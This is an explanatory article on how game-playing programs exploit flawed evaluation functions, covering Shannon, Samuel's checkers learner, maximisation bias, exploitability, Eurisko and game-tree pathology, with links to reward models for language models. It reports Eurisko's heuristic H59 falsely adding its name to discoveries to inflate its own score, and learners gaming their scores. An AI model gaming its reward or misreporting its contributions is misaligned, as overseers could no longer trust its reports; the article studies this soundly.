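# Self-play and the exploitation of flawed evaluation functions in game AI, from Samuel's checkers program to language models

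## How a game program scores positions and how that score can be exploited

A game-playing program usually chooses its moves using an evaluation function, which gives each position a score for how good it is for a player. The program prefers moves that lead to high scores. Outside a few simple games, the score is only an estimate, and for some positions it is badly wrong. Any process that selects for high scores, such as a search through possible moves or a learning algorithm, also selects for positions that the function overrates. An opponent who learns which positions the function misjudges can steer the game toward them.

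Researchers first encountered the problem in checkers in the 1950s, and later in video games and Go. It now applies to language models too, because developers train them against reward models, which are networks that have learned to score behaviour from human or machine judgements.

### Evaluation, search and policy

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon set out the design that many later programs share. He began with the ideal case, an exact evaluation function, which gives +1 to every won position, 0 to every drawn one and −1 to every lost one. To play perfectly, a program with such a function only has to evaluate the position after each legal move and choose the move with the best value.

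Nim has an exact evaluation function. Two players take turns removing one or more matches from a single pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. To evaluate a position, the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another. If every column holds an even number of ones, the player about to move loses against correct play; otherwise that player can force a win. The player to move therefore loses with piles of 1, 2 and 3 (01, 10 and 11), but can win with piles of 3, 4 and 5 by taking two matches from the pile of three.

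Nobody knows a formula like this for chess, and Shannon doubted that one exists. A machine can't calculate every game to its end either. He estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible continuations from the opening position, which would take a machine checking one every microsecond more than 10⁹⁰ years. So he proposed an approximate function. It counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. The king counts 200, so that checkmate outweighs everything else. Shannon acknowledged that such rules summarise experience and that "probably any chess principle can be contradicted by particular counter examples".

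Search makes up for part of this. The program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and chooses its move by evaluating the positions they lead to. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so White's moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, and White plays the first. Looking ahead also avoids some obvious evaluation errors. Halfway through an exchange of queens, one side is briefly a queen ahead, and the formula gives it nine points that it will lose when the other side recaptures. Shannon proposed following such exchanges to the end and evaluating only quiet positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar method in Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. Stockfish used a special search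 to resolve pending captures and checks, then added up handcrafted features with tuned weights.

A player's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. An evaluation function combined with a search is one kind of policy. A neural network that outputs a probability for every move is another, and modern programs often combine the two.

### Learning from self-play

A program can also learn its evaluation function. In self-play, it learns from games against itself, its past versions or its copies, without imitating human games. Silver and colleagues at Google's laboratory DeepMind built AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go this way from the rules alone.

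The program's network starts with random parameters. Given a position, it returns a probability for each move and a predicted result, *v*. A search guided by these outputs simulates many continuations and produces revised move probabilities, which the program uses to choose moves for both sides. When the game ends, the program applies the rules to score the result, *z*, as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the squared error (*z* − *v*)², so that its predictions move closer to the game results, and to bring its move probabilities closer to those from the search. The program plays the next games with the adjusted network.

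The result *z* comes from outside the program, but the search probabilities depend on the program's own values. An error in those values can therefore pass into the policy. The policy then determines which positions later games reach, and so which errors their results correct.

Other learners go further and take their own estimates as the target for the values as well. Q-learning, a method from 1989 that underlies many video-game agents, keeps an estimate *Q* of the total future reward for each action in each situation. After every action it moves that estimate towards

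*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ the new situation, and the maximum runs over the actions *a*′ available there; the factor γ, below 1, discounts the future. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, use the standard name for learning estimates from estimates, bootstrapping. It lets a program learn after every move without waiting for the end of the game. It also puts the program's present mistakes into its training targets.

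### What games allow researchers to check

Games suit the study of these errors because they have a true outcome, set by the rules rather than by anyone's estimate, and people can find it by playing the game to the end. Shannon chose chess partly because its permitted moves and goal are sharply defined. In most other settings, people optimise a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what they want, and they may have no easy way to tell how far the two differ.

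Neither people nor chess engines can determine the true value of most chess positions, but tablebases, which are precomputed tables of perfect play, give it for all positions with few enough pieces (*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, 2016). In *On the Road to Perfection*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) used tablebases to count the wrong moves made by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero, in endings with three and four pieces, both with and without search.

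The same check is possible in Nim at any size, because a short binary formula evaluates every position correctly. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim and compared its evaluations with the formula's. The program played well on small boards, but on larger ones its value network judged positions no better than chance. Since the formula is so short, the difficulty of the game doesn't explain this failure. Zhou and Riis attribute it to the trouble neural networks have learning whether a count is odd or even.

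A finished game is weaker evidence than a tablebase because its result depends on how well the two players played. If the loser defended badly, the winner may have started from a lost position, and a program trained on the result will learn to score that position too highly.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose that a program must choose among ten moves, each of which truly wins 50% of the time. Its evaluation function scores each move at 50 plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each score is as likely to be too high as too low, but the program chooses the move with the highest score, and the highest of ten such scores averages 57.7. The program therefore overrates its chosen move by about 7.7 points on average. With a hundred such moves, the average rises to about 12.5 points, even though the evaluation function is just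 as accurate.

This tendency of the highest-scoring option to have a score that is too high is maximisation bias. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described it in decision analysis, where people rank investments or projects by estimated value and then find the chosen one disappointing. The effect depends on how close the options are. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* that paper, put the average disappointment at 0.85 standard deviations of the error when three options are equally good, 0.54 when their true values lie one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they lie three apart. (The original paper had given 0.22 and 0.00 for the last two, so the bias fades more slowly than it first appeared.)

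The bias also arises when the errors are not normally distributed or independent. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved a lower bound for *m* equally good actions whose errors sum to zero. If the average squared error is *C*, the highest estimate must exceed the true value by at least √(*C*/(*m* − 1)). For ten such moves with a typical error of 5 points, the overestimate is at least about 1.7 points.

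So far the errors have done no harm, because all ten moves are equally good and the program will win half its games whichever it picks. As van Hasselt and colleagues note, overrating every option by the same amount is also harmless, because the ranking doesn't change. Uneven errors, however, can lead the program to pick a worse move. If the program can also choose a bad move that truly wins only 30% of the time, and the function estimates that move poorly, with an error of 20 points, the program picks it about 9% of the time. With twenty such moves, it picks one of them about 80% of the time.

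| Moves on offer | How often it picks a bad move | Average score of the chosen move | Average true value of the chosen move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sound | – | 57.7 | 50 |
| 100 sound | – | 62.5 | 50 |
| 10 sound, 1 bad | 9% | 58.5 | 48 |
| 10 sound, 20 bad | 81% | 68 | 34 |

In the last row, the program's scores predict that it will win about two games in three, the highest rate in the table, but it wins only about one in three, the lowest. This happens only when there are many bad moves and their scores have large errors. If the twenty bad moves had the same 5-point errors as the sound ones, a bad move would need an error of more than five standard deviations to get the highest score, and the program would almost never choose one. With 20-point errors, it needs an error of about 1.4 standard deviations, which is unlikely for any single move but likely for at least one of the twenty.

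Learned evaluators tend to have uneven errors like these because they are more accurate where they have seen many examples. Van Hasselt and colleagues illustrated this by fitting simple curves to the exact true values at a handful of points. The errors were larger where the points were further apart. A more flexible curve passed through every point exactly, but it was less accurate between them and produced more overestimation.

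An example in Sutton and Barto's textbook, in the section *Maximization Bias and Double Learning*, shows a learner misled in the same way. From the starting point, a move to the right ends the episode with a reward of 0. A move to the left leads to a junction with many further actions, whose rewards average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1, so going right is better on average. But after a few tries, some actions at the junction seem by chance to have positive rewards. The learner values the junction by its highest estimate, so at first it strongly favours going left. At the end of training, it still went left about 5% more often than it should have, averaged over 10,000 runs.

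Bootstrapping then spreads the error to earlier moves. The inflated maximum at the junction becomes the training target for the move that leads there, and in a longer game it would pass to the move before that. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a positive feedback loop in which overrated values raise the estimates of earlier actions. The spreading errors also put those earlier positions in the wrong order, so the policy gets worse as well as the estimates.

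When a program uses the same estimates to choose an action and to evaluate it, the luck that got the action chosen also inflates its value. The usual remedy is to choose with one set of estimates and evaluate with another. Double Q-learning does this with two sets learned from different experience. In the example with ten sound moves, an independent second score for the chosen move would average 50. With the twenty bad moves added, it would average about 34, which would show that the program was choosing some bad moves. The second score keeps the inflated value out of later training, but it would not by itself have prevented a bad choice, because the program had already chosen the move using the first set.

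### Best response and exploitability

Maximisation bias concerns how a program scores its own moves. Game theorists use exploitability to measure how far an opponent can take advantage of a policy. A best response is the policy that does best against one fixed opponent. A policy's exploitability is how much more a best response wins against it than any opponent could win against perfect play.

In rock-paper-scissors, a win can be scored as one point, a loss as minus one and a tie as zero. A player who chooses each option at random a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent, and so has an exploitability of zero. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who always chooses paper, and has an exploitability of 1. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, the opponent's best reply is still paper, which wins half the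 rounds and loses a quarter, for an exploitability of 0.25. Low exploitability only limits a player's average losses in the worst case. The random player has the lowest exploitability of the three but only breaks even on average against the player who always chooses rock, whereas always choosing paper would win every round.

Exploitability is a coarser measure in chess and Go. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) observe that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. They suggest measuring how hard the winning line is to find instead. Their method holds the program fixed as part of the environment and trains a second program to beat it by ordinary reinforcement learning. The amount of training this takes gives some indication of the first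 program's strength. But no one can compute an exact best response in a game the size of Go, so failing to find a weakness does not show that none exists.

Self-play does not necessarily lower exploitability. In its simplest form, each new version of a program trains to beat the previous one. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that this assumes a version that beats its predecessor will also beat all the earlier ones. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where a program that starts with rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, so the program appears to improve steadily, but its exploitability stays at 1. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the common countermeasure of training against a sample of past versions as well as the newest.

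### Who exploits the error

Failures that look alike can have different causes and need different fixes. Sometimes the learner exploits its own evaluator. Training pushes it towards whatever its value estimates favour, so when those estimates are wrong, its scores can rise without its results improving. This happened to an early version of Arthur Samuel's checkers program. Each game still has a clear outcome, so playing against others can expose the fault, and a more accurate evaluator would remove it.

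A learner can also exploit a badly specified score or simulator, even when its estimates are accurate. A chess program that earned points for captured material instead of for wins could score more by continuing to take pawns than by giving checkmate. Better estimates would only make it more effective at the wrong task, so the designer has to change the score, or repair the simulator if the flaw is there. A reward model falls into both cases, because it is a learned estimate of what people want and also the score that training maximises.

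In a third case, an outside opponent exploits the learner by leading it into positions that it misjudges. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that won more than 97% of their games against the Go program KataGo without playing Go well. A policy trained to beat one fixed program is called an adversarial policy. It is an approximate best response to that program, and its own objective, to win under the rules, is sound.

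Self-play can also fail when neither player exploits a flaw. Zhang and colleagues warn that training against the latest copy of itself can leave a program stuck in a local optimum, where no small change improves its play. For example, two chess programs that never attack the king have no reason to learn to defend it. Their games end in draws, and their shared evaluation function can keep rating an exposed king as safe until they meet an opponent that attacks it.

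## Early learners that corrupted their own scores, 1955 to 1983

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program in his spare time, and by 1955 he had a version that learned from its games. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes two of his learning methods and many of the ways they went wrong.

The simpler method was rote learning. The evaluation function stayed fixed, and the program saved each position it met with the score its search had given it. When a later search ended at one of those positions, the program used the saved score, which already took several further moves into account. Even this method could produce high scores that did not lead to a win. Two kings almost always beat one, so once the program had stored those endings as won, every move looked equally good and it had no basis for picking the one that made progress. Samuel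 solved this by shrinking a score slightly for each move of search behind it, so that the program favored quick wins and slow losses. Several of his early attempts at learning failed because they mishandled this problem.

### A score that served as its own measure

Samuel's second method changed the evaluation function itself. The function was a polynomial, a sum of terms each multiplied by a coefficient. Most terms compared the two sides in one respect, such as the number of squares to which each could move. Samuel supplied 38 terms, and the program used 16 at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve. After each move, it marked the active term that was proving least informative. A term with eight marks went to the back of the reserve list, and the term at the front replaced it. One further term, piece advantage, was permanent, and learning could not alter it. It counted a king as one and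 a half ordinary pieces.

To adjust the other coefficients, the program compared two scores. Before its move, it scored the current position directly and saved the result. After its move and the opponent's reply, it searched ahead from the new position to get a second score, the backed-up score. Samuel called the difference delta. If the first score was +4 and the backed-up score was +10, delta was +6. A positive delta suggested that the first score had been too low, so terms that had counted in the program's favour should have more weight and those that had counted against it should have less. A negative delta suggested the opposite.

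The program made these changes indirectly, using a running correlation for each term between the sign of the term's contribution and the sign of delta. The term with the strongest correlation received the largest coefficient. The others received coefficients smaller by powers of two, so that a term with a third of the strongest correlation got an eighth of the largest coefficient. If a correlation turned negative, the program reversed the sign of the term.

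Samuel saw that this was circular. He wrote that "the only measuring parameter available is this same scoring polynomial" that the learning was supposed to improve. The same difficulty arose decades later with language models that judge their own answers. Samuel got around it by relying on search. The further ahead a program looks, the less the quality of its evaluation function matters, so even a crude function can show which side has gained over a fairly long run of moves. Learning then brought the direct score of a position closer to its score after a search. If this had worked perfectly, scoring a position directly would have been equivalent to searching to the end of the game.

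Samuel's program used bootstrapping thirty years before Q-learning. But the target in Q-learning includes a reward from outside the learner, and Samuel's did not. In a footnote, he noted that the program might therefore keep only terms that never change and have nothing to do with good play; "for example, it might count the squares on the checkerboard". Such a function gives every position the same score. A search returns that score too, so delta, the difference between the two, is always zero, and the function is perfect by the program's own measure.

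Samuel wrote that the compulsory piece-advantage term prevents this, and he regarded the term as part of the definition of the task. He noted that if the term's sign were reversed, the program would play give-away checkers, where the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning would only make it better at losing them.

The fixed term makes a useless function less likely but does not rule one out, because the adjustable terms can offset it. If some combination of them falls whenever piece advantage rises, the program could weight them so that the total barely changes from one position to the next, and delta would again stay close to zero. Complete cancellation would require a combination that exactly offsets piece advantage in every position, and Samuel did not report that his program ever found one. But his learning rule could not have distinguished such a function from a good one, because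 it checked only whether two of the program's own scores agreed.

A learner avoids this problem if it learns from the actual result of each finished game, as the backgammon program TD-Gammon later did. Samuel's rule did not use the result as a target, but two adjustments tied its learning more closely to winning. A delta had twice the usual effect on the correlations if it involved a change in the number of pieces, and four times if it was large enough to signal an almost certain win or loss.

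The circularity also caused a problem that Samuel did observe. In his first experiments, the program compared a score computed before it adjusted its coefficients with one computed afterwards. Part of each delta therefore came from the change in the function rather than from the board, and the coefficients oscillated. Samuel compared this to the instability that long delays cause in an electrical feedback loop. He fixed it by having the program rescore the old position with the new coefficients before comparing the scores.

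### Alpha, Beta and the two test series

Game results affected the program's learning only between games. After several failed attempts to have one learner play both sides, Samuel split the program into two players. Alpha adjusted its function after every move, while Beta kept the same function for a whole game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game stopped, Beta copied Alpha's function. If Beta won or was ahead, Alpha received a black mark. After three black marks, the program set the coefficient of Alpha's leading term to zero.

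Samuel called this change "fairly drastic and arbitrary". He assumed that a losing streak meant Alpha was stuck in a local optimum and needed a large change to escape it. Alpha might instead have reached a function whose scores agreed well with one another but had little to do with winning. Removing the heaviest term would disrupt that kind of function too, so an improvement afterwards would not show which problem Alpha had.

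In the first test series, Alpha and Beta played 28 games, starting with 16 arbitrarily chosen terms of equal weight. Alpha won 16 games and lost 12.

| Games | Alpha's wins and losses | Changes of leading term | Quality of play, as Samuel reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3–4 | at least 14 | extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6–1 | at least 8 | improving, but still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5–2 | 8 | "tricky but beatable", according to fairly good amateurs |
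| 22–28 | 2–5 | at least 4 | approaching "a better-than-average player" |

Alpha had its worst results in the last seven games, when the program was playing its best checkers. Beta had been copying Alpha's improvements, so Alpha's score measured only its strength relative to a recent version of itself. Samuel expected wins to become rarer as learning went on. He also cut games off after 70 moves and judged the final position. Games in the first series averaged 68 moves, so many of the recorded wins probably came from judging unfinished games.

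Samuel therefore needed outside checks, such as playing the program against people. He also ran it through recorded games between masters and counted, at each move, how many legal alternatives it rated below the master's choice (*L*) and how many above it (*H*). The score (*L* − *H*)/(*L* + *H*) is 1 if the program always rates the master's move highest and −1 if it always rates it lowest. Of the evaluation functions he tried for rote learning, the worst scored 0.2 and the one he adopted scored about 0.6.

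The learning was also erratic. At least 20 terms had the largest coefficient at some point in the 28 games, and two of them lost first place and later regained it with their signs reversed. Samuel traced this to several faults and made four main changes.

The first fault was that opponents' bad play often led the program to make wrong corrections. If an opponent blundered, the program's position improved by more than its function had predicted. Delta was then positive, and the rule credited features of the earlier position for a gain that came from the blunder. A negative delta is better evidence that the program misjudged the position or chose the wrong move, because the search already assumes that the opponent will find the best reply. Samuel weakened the corrections for a positive delta by applying them only to terms that had disagreed with the overall score. For a negative delta, the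 program still corrected every term that had contributed.

Samuel's program also added new terms to its evaluation function too often and gave them the largest weights on too little evidence. Samuel cut the rate from one new term every eight moves to one every 32.

The third change concerned which position got the credit. The program ignored any delta below a minimum size, so it tended to reward positions that allowed a spectacular move and overlook the quieter moves that had prepared it. Samuel extended the comparison back over more moves until delta reached the minimum. This could credit a position too early in the game instead of too late, so he also replaced the earlier position's direct score with the result of a short search.

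Finally, Beta now copied Alpha's function only if Alpha had won a majority of games. A single win might be luck. Even when it wasn't, Alpha's function might have deteriorated after Alpha gained an early advantage, and Beta would then have copied a bad function.

In the first 28 games of the second series, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel took the drop in losses and the number of draws as signs that learning had become much more stable, though perhaps slower at first. But he warned that the two series were not strictly comparable. Beta copied Alpha less often in the second series, partly by design and partly because a programming error disabled the copying for some of the tests. Alpha was therefore often playing an opponent that had fallen behind, and would have won more often even if it had learned no better than before.

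Samuel concluded in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that both methods had improved the program's play "in spite of the absence of absolute standards". The second had learned faster but soon levelled off, which he blamed on the list of terms that people had written for it. He now thought an improved form of book learning, in which the program learned from masters' recorded moves, was much superior. The program still fell well short of the best players. In a 1965 match, the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games played by mail, though the program drew one hurried game across the board.

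### Eurisko and the Traveller fleets

Samuel's program could change its coefficients and swap its terms, but it could not change the procedure that evaluated them. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had no such limit at first. Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived it in 1976 as a successor to his Automated Mathematician, which had combined simple ideas about sets into new mathematical concepts. The journalist Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the earlier program ran out of discoveries after about 200, and that the share of its concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to under 10%. Lenat concluded that the program needed new heuristics, or rules of thumb, as its subject matter grew, and he designed Eurisko to discover them.

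Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program, Eurisko, that stored every concept and heuristic as a record with named slots. One slot held the item's Worth, a number from 0 to 1000, and another recorded who or what had created it. Heuristics could act on any record, including those of other heuristics. When several heuristics could apply to a task, Eurisko chose among them partly by Worth, preferring higher values.

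Eurisko once tried to generalise a successful heuristic, H12, by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The new version's conditions were met far more often, but it was useful no more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Most of these rules were likely to be too sweeping, so the program gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded how it performed. It eventually kept the rule about "and" and "or" and a modified version of one other.

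Lenat's best-known test of Eurisko used Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Players in its Trillion Credit Squadron tournament had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 ships, under more than 100 pages of rules. Each ship had about 50 parameters, including its armour, weapons, fuel and agility. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to describe the game and gave Eurisko a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. The game's designers had concluded from a mathematical model that a fleet of about this kind was the best possible.

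Eurisko altered the fleets at random and simulated battles between them. After each battle it listed the differences between winner and loser and turned them into candidate design rules. It tested these on past battles and, if several passed, on new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others. The rules that passed guided further changes. Eurisko also changed the Worth of individual weapons. It lowered the energy gun's from 500 to 100 because ships could afford enough armour to make the gun harmless. Sometimes three fleets beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Eurisko then kept all three with a lower Worth and tried a very different design.

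After some 10,000 battles, by Johnson's count, the program arrived at a fleet of 96 ships. Most were slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, Eurisko lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost about 5 of its 20. After four exchanges Eurisko had 46 ships left and the enemy had one. The fleet also included a tiny, unarmed ship that normal weapons could not hit. The idea came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat was the only survivor on one side and the other side could not destroy it. If the main fleet was losing, the small ship could hold the line while the others withdrew for repairs, and the battle would in effect start again. In the 1981 final, Lenat explained this to his opponent, who did a few calculations and surrendered.

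The organisers banned repairs and made other changes for 1982. Eurisko produced a fast, unarmoured fleet and won again. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to discontinue the tournament if he entered and won a third time, so he withdrew.

Lenat described Eurisko's discoveries as "synergistic loopholes rather than genuine naval insights". Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them crews of 101, so the first such hit still left enough crew. The flaw was in the rules as a model of naval combat, not in the program's estimates, since fleets that won in simulation went on to win the tournament.

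### The heuristic that took credit for other discoveries

H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, exploited the program's own evaluator. It quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum, but when Lenat examined the rule he could not see what made it so valuable. After monitoring it, he found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture of high Worth, H59 falsely added its own name to the list of discoverers.

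The fault was in how Eurisko judged its heuristics. It tested ship designs in simulated battles, and a heuristic could not change the result of a battle by editing a record. But a heuristic's Worth depended partly on the discoveries recorded under its name, and heuristics could edit those records, which let H59 gain Worth without improving any ship design.

Lenat found this kind of manipulation particularly hard to prevent. The rules had full access to Eurisko's code, so they could also have altered any ordinary safeguard he added. He eventually created a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify, but he gave no figures for how well it worked. This kind of protection can stop a rule from altering the records, but a rule can still earn undeserved Worth if the criteria are poor, for example by producing conjectures that the program wrongly rates as interesting.

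Another faulty heuristic was that all heuristics written by the machine were terrible and should be eliminated. Eurisko applied this rule and chose the rule itself as one of the first to delete.

Lenat also kept errors from accumulating. During the Traveller work he went through the results after every 12 hours or so of running, deleted heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. His involvement makes it hard to say how much of the success was Eurisko's. He credited the 1981 win about 60% to himself and 40% to the program, and wrote that neither could have won alone. He attributed all the innovative designs to Eurisko. His own part was to recognise the value of some of them and to catch errors that would have wasted a great deal of the program's time.

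Some of the evidence supports Lenat. Nobody connected with Eurisko had played the game before the 1981 tournament, so he had no expertise of his own to pass on, and the winning fleet looked nothing like the one he had supplied. Two tournament victories are also a much firmer result than a high Worth. But at least one other entrant had reached a similar, though less extreme, design. The fleet that came second in 1981 also had ships with heavy armour, low agility and few large weapons. And Lenat reported no run in which Eurisko designed a fleet without his regular corrections, which would have tested his 60/40 estimate directly.

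## When deeper search makes play worse, 1973 onwards

Samuel relied on search to correct his evaluation function. This usually works in chess, where programs grew stronger for decades largely by searching deeper. But a deeper search also examines more positions, including more that the function overrates. Whether it corrects the function's errors or chooses moves because of them depends on the game and on how the errors are spread across its positions.

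### The horizon effect

A program that searches a fixed number of moves ahead may respond to an unavoidable loss with moves that delay it beyond that limit, and then treat the loss as avoided. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named this the horizon effect and traced it to the interaction between the evaluation function and the rules for ending a search.

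Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, explains one of Berliner's examples. A black pawn attacks White's bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but Black then traps it by advancing another pawn to c4. The program, playing White, searches three half-moves ahead (a half-move is a move by one side) and after that considers only captures. It finds that it can first push a pawn to e5. Black takes the pawn and the bishop retreats to b3, which completes the three half-moves. No capture then wins the bishop, and the program does not consider the pawn advance to c4 because it is not a capture. The program therefore calculates that it has given up a pawn to save the bishop, when it will actually lose both.

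On its next turn the threat is still there, so the program delays it again, this time by giving up a rook for a bishop. Programs of the period could go on like this for five or six moves and turn a winning position into a hopeless one. Their evaluation functions were no less accurate in these positions than before, but the search chose the line with the highest score, and delaying a loss just beyond the search depth raised a line's score.

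The horizon can also make a program take a gain too early. In another of Berliner's positions, White can advance a pawn at once and win a knight for it. A slower plan would turn the pawn into a queen without letting Black give up the knight for it, but this takes more than three half-moves, so the program doesn't find it.

One early remedy was to extend the best line by two half-moves and check that the threat was really gone. This exposed threats that took one move to carry out, but not those that took longer. Faster computers have moved the horizon much further away. Friedel reports that today's programs need a second or two to solve an endgame that many programs failed to win in 1983.

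### How errors grow in a search

Berliner's programs would have played better if they had looked further ahead. But around 1980, Donald Beal and Dana Nau independently found games in which a program chooses worse moves the deeper it searches, an effect called game-tree pathology.

In the simplest model, every position is either won or lost. The program searches to a fixed depth and evaluates the positions there, called leaves. Each evaluation has the same probability of being wrong, independently of the others. The program then works back to the current position by minimax, the method in Shannon's example, taking the best value where it is to move and the worst where its opponent is to move.

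Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009), in *Error Minimizing Minimax*, give a small example with an error rate of 10%. White has two moves, and Black has two replies to each. White's first move wins, because both replies leave White in a won position. The second move loses, because one reply wins for Black.

The program sees that the first move wins only if it judges both leaves below it correctly. This happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so it misjudges the move 19% of the time. It mistakes the second move for a win only if it gets Black's winning reply wrong and the other reply right, which happens 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the time. The other 91% of the time, the second move correctly looks like a loss. White's position is won, but the search scores it as lost when both moves look like losses, which happens 0.19 × 0.91 = 17.3% of the time. Evaluating the position directly would give the wrong result only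 10% of the time.

The extra level of search also makes the program's choice of move worse. If the program evaluated White's two moves directly and tossed a coin whenever they tied, it would choose the winning move 90% of the time. With the extra level, it does so 86% of the time.

Most of the damage occurs after White's first move, when Black is to move in a lost position. All of Black's replies lose, so if the program misjudges even one of them, Black appears to be winning. In a position with two winning moves, the program goes wrong only if it misjudges both, which happens 1% of the time. Wilson and colleagues argue that any game that both players can win must contain positions where every move loses. These positions don't always make a deeper search worse. If every move from a lost position gives the opponent two winning replies, the error after two levels is only about 2%.

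In some games the errors grow with every level. Suppose each player has two moves per turn, and the function gives each leaf a 50% chance of its top score for White, independently of the others. The top score then goes to 75% of the positions where White chooses between two leaves. One level up, Black chooses the worse of two such positions for White, and the figure falls to 56%. After ten levels it is 98%. If the share of leaves with the top score had been below about 38%, the figure would have fallen towards zero instead. Either way, nearly every move ends up with the same score, and the program has to choose at random.

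Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, proved a general version of this result. The proof assumes that every position has at least some minimum chance of getting the top score, and that this chance depends only to a limited extent on the scores of other positions at the same depth. If there are also enough moves per turn and no line of play ends early, deeper search makes it increasingly likely that all moves get the same score, until the search reaches the end of the game, where the rules determine the true values.

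### Why chess mostly escapes

Chess and checkers programs do not behave like this. To find out why, Nau compared two versions of a simple game invented by the computer scientist Judea Pearl in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982). The board is a grid of ones and zeros. The players take turns cutting it in half and discarding one half until a single square remains, which decides the winner. The evaluation function counts the remaining ones.

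In Pearl's version, each square is set at random, independently of the rest. In Nau's second version, each possible move adds or subtracts a point at random, and a final square is a one if the moves leading to it add up to more than zero. Positions that share most of their moves therefore tend to be about equally strong. The table gives the chance of choosing correctly between a winning and a losing move with 14 moves left in the game.

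| Half-moves searched | Pearl's game | Game with similar neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 88% |
| 4 | 58% | 92% |
| 8 | 56% | 96% |
| 12 | 50% | 98% |

In Pearl's game, a search of 12 half-moves did no better than a coin toss. Searching one half-move deeper would have made the choice perfect in both games, because the remaining positions would have been simple enough to judge without error.

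Nau suggested that chess and checkers are closer to the second game, since one move usually changes the strength of a position only a little. The small example above shows why this would help. If a player is strong throughout a region of the game, most of that player's moves win, and the search has to misjudge several of them to get the position wrong. In his 1983 experiments, Nau also varied the number of moves available per turn. With seven moves left in Pearl's game, searching five half-moves ahead instead of one raised accuracy from 76% to 81% when there were two moves available per turn, but lowered it from 59% to 54% when there were five. The second game, in which neighbouring positions are similar in strength, never became pathological.

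Another proposed explanation is that evaluations become more accurate towards the end of a game, so a deeper search uses better information. In Pearl's game, looking one half-move ahead gave the right choice 59% of the time with 15 moves left and 95% with three left, but deeper search still did harm. Pearl calculated that in games of this kind the evaluation error would have to fall by more than half with each extra level to prevent pathology.

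Pearl thought early endings were a better explanation. When he added final positions at random throughout the tree, the pathology disappeared. Checkmates and other quick wins have this effect in chess, because they give the search some exact values among the estimates. Pearl accepted that similarity between neighbouring positions can also remove pathology, but he doubted that neighbouring positions in real games are similar enough.

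Luštrek, in *Pathology in heuristic search*, showed that neither similarity nor early endings is strictly necessary to avoid the pathology. It disappeared when he replaced the wins and losses in Beal's model with scores on a continuous scale and gave each score a normally distributed error. Near the start of the search, positions are close to even, so a small error can turn a narrow win into an apparent loss. Deeper in the search, more positions are clearly won or lost, and the same error rarely changes which side appears to be winning. Evaluations in this model therefore distinguish wins from losses more reliably with depth, although the size of the numerical error stays the same.

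When Luštrek allowed only a few possible scores, instead of the thousands that chess programs use, deeper search again made play worse. Minimax discards the extreme scores at each level, so a small set of scores soon shrinks to two.

Deeper search can improve the choice of move even when it makes the scores less accurate. Wilson and colleagues describe an experiment by Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko in which this happened in endings with a king and rook against a king. The decisions improved because deeper search shifted the scores of all the moves by similar amounts and largely preserved their order.

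Pathology does occur in parts of real games. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, studied two chess endgames and a modified form of kalah, an African board game. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, report that in that study deeper search made play worse in 5.5% to 9.2% of the chess positions, though it helped overall. Kalah was the first real game to show pathology throughout, provided players had enough moves to choose from.

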